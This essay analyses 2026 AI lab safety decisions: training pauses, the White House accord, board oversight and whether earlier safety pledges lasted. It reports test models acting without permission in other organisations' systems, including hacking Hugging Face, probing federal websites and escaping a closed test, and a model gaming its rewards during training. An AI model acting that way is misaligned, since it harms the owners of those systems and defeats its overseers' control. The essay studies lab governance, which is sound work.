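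Most employees did not sign the July letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. In November 2023, more than 90 percent of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. The letter contained no such threat, but some of its signatories would be very hard to replace.

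### The incidents and the first pauses

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had acted without permission in other organizations' computer systems.

Right after its July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use the internet, then resumed that work in stages. On August 7, it delayed a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

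On August 18, OpenAI revealed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

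The company also introduced a rule for stopping work in future. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to say that it had paused any work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. On August 31, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes several pauses after the July incidents. The company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement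 learning for several weeks. Most of that training had restarted by publication.

The same document shows that Anthropic had slowed down before the summer. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Public anger cannot explain these decisions, because Anthropic made them before the incidents and the July letter. Anthropic did have a commercial reason to fix the problem, though, since a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product.

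OpenAI continued developing models while parts of its training were paused. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on August 28 the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This did not necessarily violate the pause, which applied only to particular kinds of work. OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than a month after announcing its delay.

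### Warnings and a second pause in September

On September 6, OpenAI published two essays. In one, it reported that its research staff were using AI agents for 3.1 workdays of effort for every day a human worked. In the other, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company could responsibly keep expanding at top speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He also wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and governments enforcing them. Yet he thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to build defenses against other AI systems.

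*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, though Fortune dates it to the day before. Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and that the two companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either of faking it.

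Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men kept their jobs after making these statements, which suggests that Anthropic could not easily silence its researchers or did not want to.

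A few days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary slowdown with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was using up its computing capacity, so Altman's caution was not due to a shortage of customers.

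In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, hours after disclosing more unexpected behavior by its agents, this time on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

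By then, Public First had completed its poll on the risk of AI destroying humanity, and Reuters and Ipsos had completed a survey, conducted September 17–20, in which 55 percent of respondents said slowing AI development would be good. The second pause is therefore one of the few decisions that the September polls could have influenced. But the new incidents are a more obvious trigger, since OpenAI announced the pause right after disclosing them.

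### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

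The text takes up one page. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
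2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams running the controls, receives their reports and the auditors' findings, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

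The fourth layer is the closest any of these decisions came to board-level oversight. It could give directors a source of information other than the managers who want to launch a model. Relying on such managers for information was one of the weaknesses of OpenAI's board in 2023. The committee's power is much less clear. Ensuring that a company fixes a problem could mean halting a release until the problem is fixed, or accepting a promise to fix it afterward. With an explicit veto, the committee would not depend on how management interprets "ensuring".

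OpenAI and Anthropic already have board-level safety committees, so the accord would change more at Google, Meta and xAI, which leave release decisions to management. Committee members there could still find it hard to defy a controlling founder.

#### Who would enforce it

No regulator or court has the job of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. A company could openly drop its auditor without breaking any law, though it could be sued for falsely telling investors it had hired one.

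Trump could still penalize a company informally, and Anthropic knew the possible consequences of losing his favor from its dispute with the Pentagon. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Fear of displeasing Trump is also an unreliable way to enforce caution when he wants companies to move fast. Three days before the pact was signed, the Associated Press had quoted him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

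Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. That same day, OpenAI presented new products designed to act more independently. *The New York Times* reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the hacks, and that executives had dismissed their concerns.

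### November and the December deadlines

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

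The summer's incidents happened during testing, and some involved models that no customer could use, so a company that kept a dangerous model to itself would look cautious to the public but could still have an incident. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Keeping a model secret would also weaken reputational pressure, because customers and journalists can't object to a model they have never heard of.

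On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over safety concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). AiSeek's news digest *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks and reports that smaller research projects continued and that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety and security work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

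The White House then set the accord's first deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Neither deadline applies to the board committees. Because the standards come after the hiring deadline, auditors will start work before they have a common standard to audit against, and each company may at first choose what its auditor examines.

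### Who made the decisions

There is no public record of a board making any of these decisions. OpenAI's August statement mentions neither its board nor its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's mentions neither its board nor its trust. Directors may have privately approved the pauses, or even demanded them. Outsiders can identify only the executives who announced the decisions, and in several cases only the company.

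The table applies the three tests of a board-level safety commitment in order: whether a body above the chief executive adopted it, whether it specifies a power to stop a project, and whether it would be hard to reverse.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who announced or signed it | Result on the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Endorsing the employees' letter | OpenAI and Anthropic | Fails all three, since it asks the government to act |
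| August 7 | Delaying Astra | OpenAI | Fails all three as a one-time decision |
| August 18 | Disclosing a training pause and a 30-minute rule | OpenAI | Meets the second in part, because it names teams that should pause work |
| August 31 | Disclosing pauses in testing and training | Anthropic | Fails all three |
| Late September | Pausing training again | OpenAI | Fails all three, since the company decides when to resume |
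| September 29 | Signing the White House accord | Executives of six companies | Fails the first, is unclear on the second, and has only a political cost on the third |
| November 30 | Delaying the next model | Dario Amodei | Fails all three |

A pause can reduce danger without passing any of these tests, and stopping training for two weeks does more than forming a committee that never meets. But the pauses did not transfer authority, since the people who stopped the training could restart it whenever they chose.

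Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same complaint about the summer pauses. He called them a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Whether public opinion caused the pauses

The first pauses came before the September polls, so those polls cannot have caused them. But many Americans had been worried about AI since 2023, and OpenAI's executives could have known that before September.

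Public worry changed little between spring and summer, so it cannot by itself explain why a company paused in August and not in May. The incidents can explain the timing, because they happened just before the pauses.

But concern that stays the same can still be necessary for a pause. Suppose Cedar's directors are considering a two-week pause that would cost $70 million, roughly in line with the $450 million cost of their three-month delay. Before an incident, they think the pause would reduce the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point. Afterward, they think it would reduce it by two points. The accident would cost Cedar $2 billion if the public were indifferent to AI and $10 billion if the public were alarmed. The expected saving is the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss:

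| | Indifferent public | Alarmed public |
|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | $10 million | $50 million |
| After an incident | $40 million | $200 million |

Only the last figure is more than $70 million, so Cedar pauses only if there has been an incident and the public is alarmed. If the public had been indifferent, Cedar would have carried on after the incident, but an observer who saw the pause follow the incident would conclude that public opinion had nothing to do with it. The timing of a decision can show what triggered it but can't rule out a cause that was already present.

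#### What the companies said and what they stopped

OpenAI gave three reasons for its August pause: the July incident, Astra's possible hacking ability and rapid progress in its own research. Its framework had also committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Anthropic said it needed time to install monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Neither company mentioned public opinion.

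Companies' stated reasons are weak evidence, because few executives would admit to changing a safety decision to improve their image. What the companies chose to stop is better evidence. A company trying mainly to calm the public would probably delay its best-known products. OpenAI delayed Astra but released it within a month, while it was still restricting internal work that customers never see. The restrictions closely matched recent failures, such as models reaching the internet from places where they should have had no access.

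Both companies also disclosed their training pauses after the fact. Anthropic suspended some of its training for part of August without saying so publicly. An undisclosed pause cannot win public approval, so the desire for approval explains the announcements better than it explains the pauses. Nolan thought OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, which fits the charge that safety warnings are partly publicity. Concern for reputation could also have influenced the decisions to pause if executives expected the pauses to become public eventually.

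#### Staff pressure

Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the July letter, and Nolan describes them as partly a response to it. The timing is consistent with this, since both companies announced their training pauses after the letter. But OpenAI had restricted its research systems immediately after the incident, apparently before the letter appeared. Amodei and Pachocki signed the letter, so it was partly a statement by the companies' leaders as well as pressure on them.

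The threat of resignations may have mattered more than the letter. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Companies were competing so hard for researchers that some pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars, so losing researchers could delay a company by more than two weeks.

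Employees did change at least one decision that was not about training. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) cites Brockman's decision to drop a planned $25 million political donation as an example of researchers' influence. But if *The New York Times* is right that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the incidents, staff concern alone had not been enough to make them act, and they did so once something had gone wrong in public.

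Public opinion may also influence a company through pressure from its staff. A researcher whose friends and relatives think the work is reckless might be quicker to sign a letter or resign. But Coxon and Hubinger cited their own assessment of the technology, and both knew far more about it than most poll respondents. The influence may well have gone mainly from worried researchers to the public.

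#### Government pressure

The companies had good reason to think the government could stop them. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In June, Trump signed an order in which he asked for a month of government access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period in an earlier draft was 90 days. By August 10, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

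Even so, there is little sign that officials ordered the August pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI may still have been responding to government power by acting before officials could force it to. This explanation is less likely for the September pause because Trump opposed a slowdown.

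The accord differs from the companies' other decisions because they signed it at the White House at the president's invitation. It also has the clearest link to public opinion. The midterm elections were five weeks away, data centers had become a political problem for Republicans, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Public concern may therefore have influenced the companies through a president who wanted to be seen to act. If so, it led to an agreement without penalties, signed shortly after the president had promised not to slow the industry down.

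#### Stock market listings

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to pause and a reason to keep the pause short. A company that could not control its own agents might frighten investors, and a two-week pause was a way to reassure them without giving up much. A longer pause could let a rival get ahead just as investors were deciding what the company was worth.

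Altman delayed OpenAI's listing, saying the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This counts against the idea that he had paused training mainly to sell shares sooner. However, OpenAI could wait because it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after its shares began trading. By then, the company had raised its $81 billion, so the delay could not have helped sell those shares. It might still have been a response to shareholders' worries about safety, or Anthropic might have felt freer to slow down once it had the money.

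#### Comparing the companies

The public had similar general fears about AI regardless of which company was building it, but by September 2 only two leading companies had announced training pauses. Comparing them with two companies that had not announced pauses helps narrow down what caused the pauses.

| Company | Signatories of the July letter on the first day | Stock market listing | Training pause announced by September 2 |
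|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | In preparation | Yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | In preparation | Yes |
| Google | 191 | Already listed | No |
| Meta | 62 | Already listed | No |

Meta had also disclosed an incident, so an incident alone was not enough to make a company announce a pause. The two companies that paused had the most signatories, and both were about to list their shares. Pressure from staff or investors could explain the pauses, but four companies are too few to separate the two effects. The incidents also differed in seriousness. OpenAI's was the only one disclosed by mid-August in which a model had broken out of a closed test rather than been given internet access.

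The evidence therefore suggests that the incidents triggered the summer pauses and that staff pressure probably contributed. Public fear may have given the companies more to lose from another incident, but it isn't needed to explain any of the summer decisions. Public opinion could have played a larger part in Anthropic's November delay, since no incident prompted it. But the delay came six days after the Axios report on staff doubts, 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement and less than a month after the midterms, so several kinds of pressure could explain it equally well.

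### Records that would settle the question

Board minutes and internal messages from July and August would show when each company decided to pause and who wanted to. If OpenAI's executives chose the training pause before July 28, the letter could not have caused it. If the directors insisted on a pause over management's objections, the board has more power than its public record suggests.

The most convincing evidence that public opinion mattered would be a record of executives comparing a longer pause with a shorter one and choosing the longer because they feared a public reaction. A presentation on private polling shortly before a decision would also be useful, as would a forecast of lost customers after a second incident, but a general remark about trust would not be enough.

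Anthropic's records could also show when it made its November decision. If the company decided before its listing, the money from the listing could not have made it feel freer to slow down. Drafts of the accord and correspondence with the White House would show who proposed the board committee and whether anyone suggested giving it a veto. If a company had a veto clause removed, that would be strong evidence of symbolic adoption.

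Outsiders may see some of these records. The four nonprofits that sued the leading AI companies in November could demand documents and question executives under oath if a judge lets the case proceed. Congress can call executives to testify, and California's attorney general already has regular meetings with OpenAI. Because companies know that a court may one day read their minutes, they could leave out the arguments that decided a vote. Testimony from people who have left the companies would be a useful check on those minutes.

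## Whether safety promises made under pressure last

AI companies have already weakened or abandoned several of the safety promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The pauses and the White House accord of 2026 are too recent to show whether companies keep their promises once attention fades.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, none of which gave anyone the power to stop a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple the following July. The companies promised to test new models for dangers, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot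 do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

The first companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments a few months after the open letters of spring 2023, while general concern about AI was rising sharply in Pew's polls. The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it created no way to monitor them and no penalty for breaking a promise.

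*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, perhaps because the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments.

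Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI had the highest total score, 83 percent, but only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, the indicator closest to internal oversight.

The scores measure disclosure better than they measure changes in behavior. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would score badly. Companies could also score well by doing only what they would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models.

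### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts 13 signatories that did not yet have one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

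Governments applied most of the pressure this time. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 36 percent of respondents were concerned about extinction, a smaller share than in 2023.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks and six other signatories did not. The six included Mistral of France and Zhipu of China (now Z.ai). Both still lacked a framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

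Stelling's team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and who is responsible for them. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The median company scored 18 percent, but a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54 percent. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

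The table gives both sets of scores. A dash means that the researchers did not score the company.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul framework, overall | Seoul framework, governance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 49% |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | 21% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 15% |
| IBM | 53% | – | – |
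| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | 23% |
| Salesforce | 50% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | 7% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | – | – |
| Apple | 13% | – | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | 38% |
| xAI | – | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | – | 10% | 18% |

The lower scores for Seoul do not show that companies became less careful after 2023, because the second team used a much stricter standard.

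Few of the frameworks gave directors a clear role. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 percent on oversight by a board-level risk committee, Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine companies scored 10 percent or less.

Some companies weakened their frameworks soon after writing them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework. It also released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had promised.

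### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company said such systems could pose an existential risk and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's safety team said it never got close to the 20 percent of computing power the company had promised (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary by daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

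The pledge set no schedule for delivering the computing. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or almost everything in the fourth year. If OpenAI had spread the computing evenly over 48 months, the team should have received about 4 percent in its first ten months (20 × 10/48). If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of it at the end, no one could have proved a shortfall before 2027, as long as the team still existed.

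OpenAI announced no replacement for the pledge and did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, one of the departing leaders, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on future ones. Their reply could justify closing the team, but it does not explain why executives had refused it chips. Lawfare points out that computing power is OpenAI's main expense, so the pledge would have been expensive to keep.

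OpenAI gave in much faster to another complaint that month, after Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and promised to fix the paperwork. Former employees could read their own contracts, but outsiders could not check which team was using the company's chips.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

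OpenAI's December 2023 safety framework allowed it to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that framework with a new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In explaining the change, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

The company set four conditions for doing so. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

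OpenAI presented the exception as a response to changes in the industry. This argument has some merit, because if an equally dangerous model is already on sale, a company that holds back its own may lose customers without making anyone safer.

Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism, and that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If every company may relax its rules until they are only slightly stricter than its least careful rival's, one reckless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met most of the conditions.

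The framework has still influenced at least one decision since then, the brief delay of Astra in August 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

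The policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025, the company introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them for more capable models. It also admitted to some breaches, including one case in which it completed its tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The exact deadline made the breach easy to identify, and Anthropic then extended the interval to six months.

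Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the commitment to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It describes its new safety targets as public goals rather than "hard commitments". In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate, though a company without a safety policy would be equally free to do so.

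Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- **Slow government action.** It had hoped that evidence from its tests would persuade governments and other companies to act.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The policy might eventually have required protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND considered "currently not possible".

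Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic was claiming that a pause by one careful company could leave the public less safe, which is a stronger claim than in the fictional case of Cedar, which lost only money by delaying alone.

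*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. A Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their own commitments to pause.

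Anthropic already faced competition when it promised in 2023 to pause if necessary. But by 2026 its models were much closer to the point where keeping the promise could be very expensive, and the company said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching that point. If a company can drop a commitment to pause just before it would have to pause, the commitment offers little protection against the most dangerous models.

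In Anthropic's defense, it explained the change publicly and at length, which xAI had not done when it weakened its framework. It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the authority to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. This gave the trustees better access to information, but the company had dropped its clearest rule for acting on that information two months earlier.

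### Whether the public noticed

Publications for readers outside the AI field covered Anthropic's change, including The Wall Street Journal, PC Gamer and the Indian news site Firstpost. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a retreat across the industry. The public could have learned about the changes from this coverage, but it doesn't show how many people did or whether they cared.

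General polls show no clear reaction to OpenAI's 2025 exception. Confidence in AI companies was as low in Pew's 2026 survey as in 2024, and ChatGPT use kept growing. Pew finished its 2026 survey the day before Anthropic's new policy took effect, so it could not have measured a reaction to that change, and Gallup's question about trust was too broad to isolate one. None of these surveys included a question about whether people had heard of a broken or weakened promise.

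Anthropic's sales also kept growing after February 2026, and its stock market listing in November set a record. These figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became major news in the same month as the policy change, and may have attracted customers whom the change would otherwise have put off.

Specialists noticed, but even they did not penalize Anthropic heavily. It kept first place and a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index. Investors still bought its shares after the critics' statement in November.

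The broken pledge may have hurt OpenAI more, because the company needed safety researchers. Kahn counted at least six who had left in the months before May 2024, besides the two leaders of Superalignment. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leadership. The departures had several causes, including the crisis over Altman's dismissal, so the broken pledge's share of the damage is unknown.

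### What ratings reveal about boards

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Their grades for governance and accountability were:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

These grades are a poor measure of a board's power, because three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing and only one concerns the company's structure. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy, without giving its directors any new authority.

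In their comments on safety frameworks, the reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders could override its internal Safety Advisory Group and that Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment. They found no clear body at Google DeepMind that could halt a deployment independently of executives, and no defined decision-maker at xAI.

The formal role of overseers has grown mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had the strongest oversight. OpenAI's safety committee gained legal backing in October 2025, and Anthropic's trust gained its powers over outside review six months later. The 2026 accord could lead the other companies that signed it to create board committees.

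Such ratings are also limited because the institute relies mainly on what companies publish or report about themselves, and only five of the nine answered its survey. Written policies can also differ from conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored almost as well as OpenAI's, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing the company.

The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area, so a change in the panel could change a grade. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

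Rankings also depend on what the raters measure. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in Stelling's study of written frameworks (21 versus 20 percent), but well below it in the institute's broader index (1.32 versus 2.01 points, on a scale where an A is worth 4).

### Which promises lasted

| Promise | Who adopted it | How precise it was | Who outside the company could enforce it | Result |
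|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies | Mostly vague | No one | Average score of 53% by the end of 2024 |
| A fifth of computing power, 2023 | OpenAI's management | A number without a schedule | No one | Never delivered |
| Pausing if safeguards fall behind, 2023 | Anthropic, with its board's approval | Detailed for early models, largely undefined for later ones | No one | Removed after 29 months |
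| Publishing a safety framework, 2024 | The companies | A clear task and deadline | No one at first, though some states now require it | Twelve companies published and six did not |
| A safety committee that can halt releases, 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit board, in agreement with two attorneys general | Names the committee and its power | The attorneys general | Still in force |

Companies were more likely to publish a document than to give up chips or training time. Publishing takes few resources, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Adopting a framework that no one can enforce may also be symbolic, so the twelve published frameworks are weak evidence that companies will keep promises that require more resources.

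Anthropic's commitment to pause did not last, despite its board's approval, because the company could revise the policy without an outsider's consent. Even a legal commitment may not last if the people who made it still control it. For example, xAI gave up its public benefit status.

Skeptics of reputational pressure expect promises to weaken when public attention fades. As they would predict, OpenAI's 2025 exception came when concern about extinction was near its lowest point in YouGov's polls. But Anthropic's change came while concern was rising, and OpenAI was denying chips to its Superalignment team within months of the 2023 warnings. Cost and competition explain these three cases better than fading public interest does.

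OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is the only promise in the table that combines a specific power to stop a release with outside enforcement. Its survival is encouraging, but it was only about 13 months old in early December 2026, and Anthropic's commitment to pause was also intact at that age. The five promises differ in how much they demand of the company as well as in precision and enforcement, so they cannot show which of these matters most. They suggest that companies tend to keep promises that demand little, and that outside enforcement may help with more demanding ones. Better evidence would come from a case in which OpenAI's committee blocked a release that the company badly needed, and the company then asked the attorneys general to weaken the committee.
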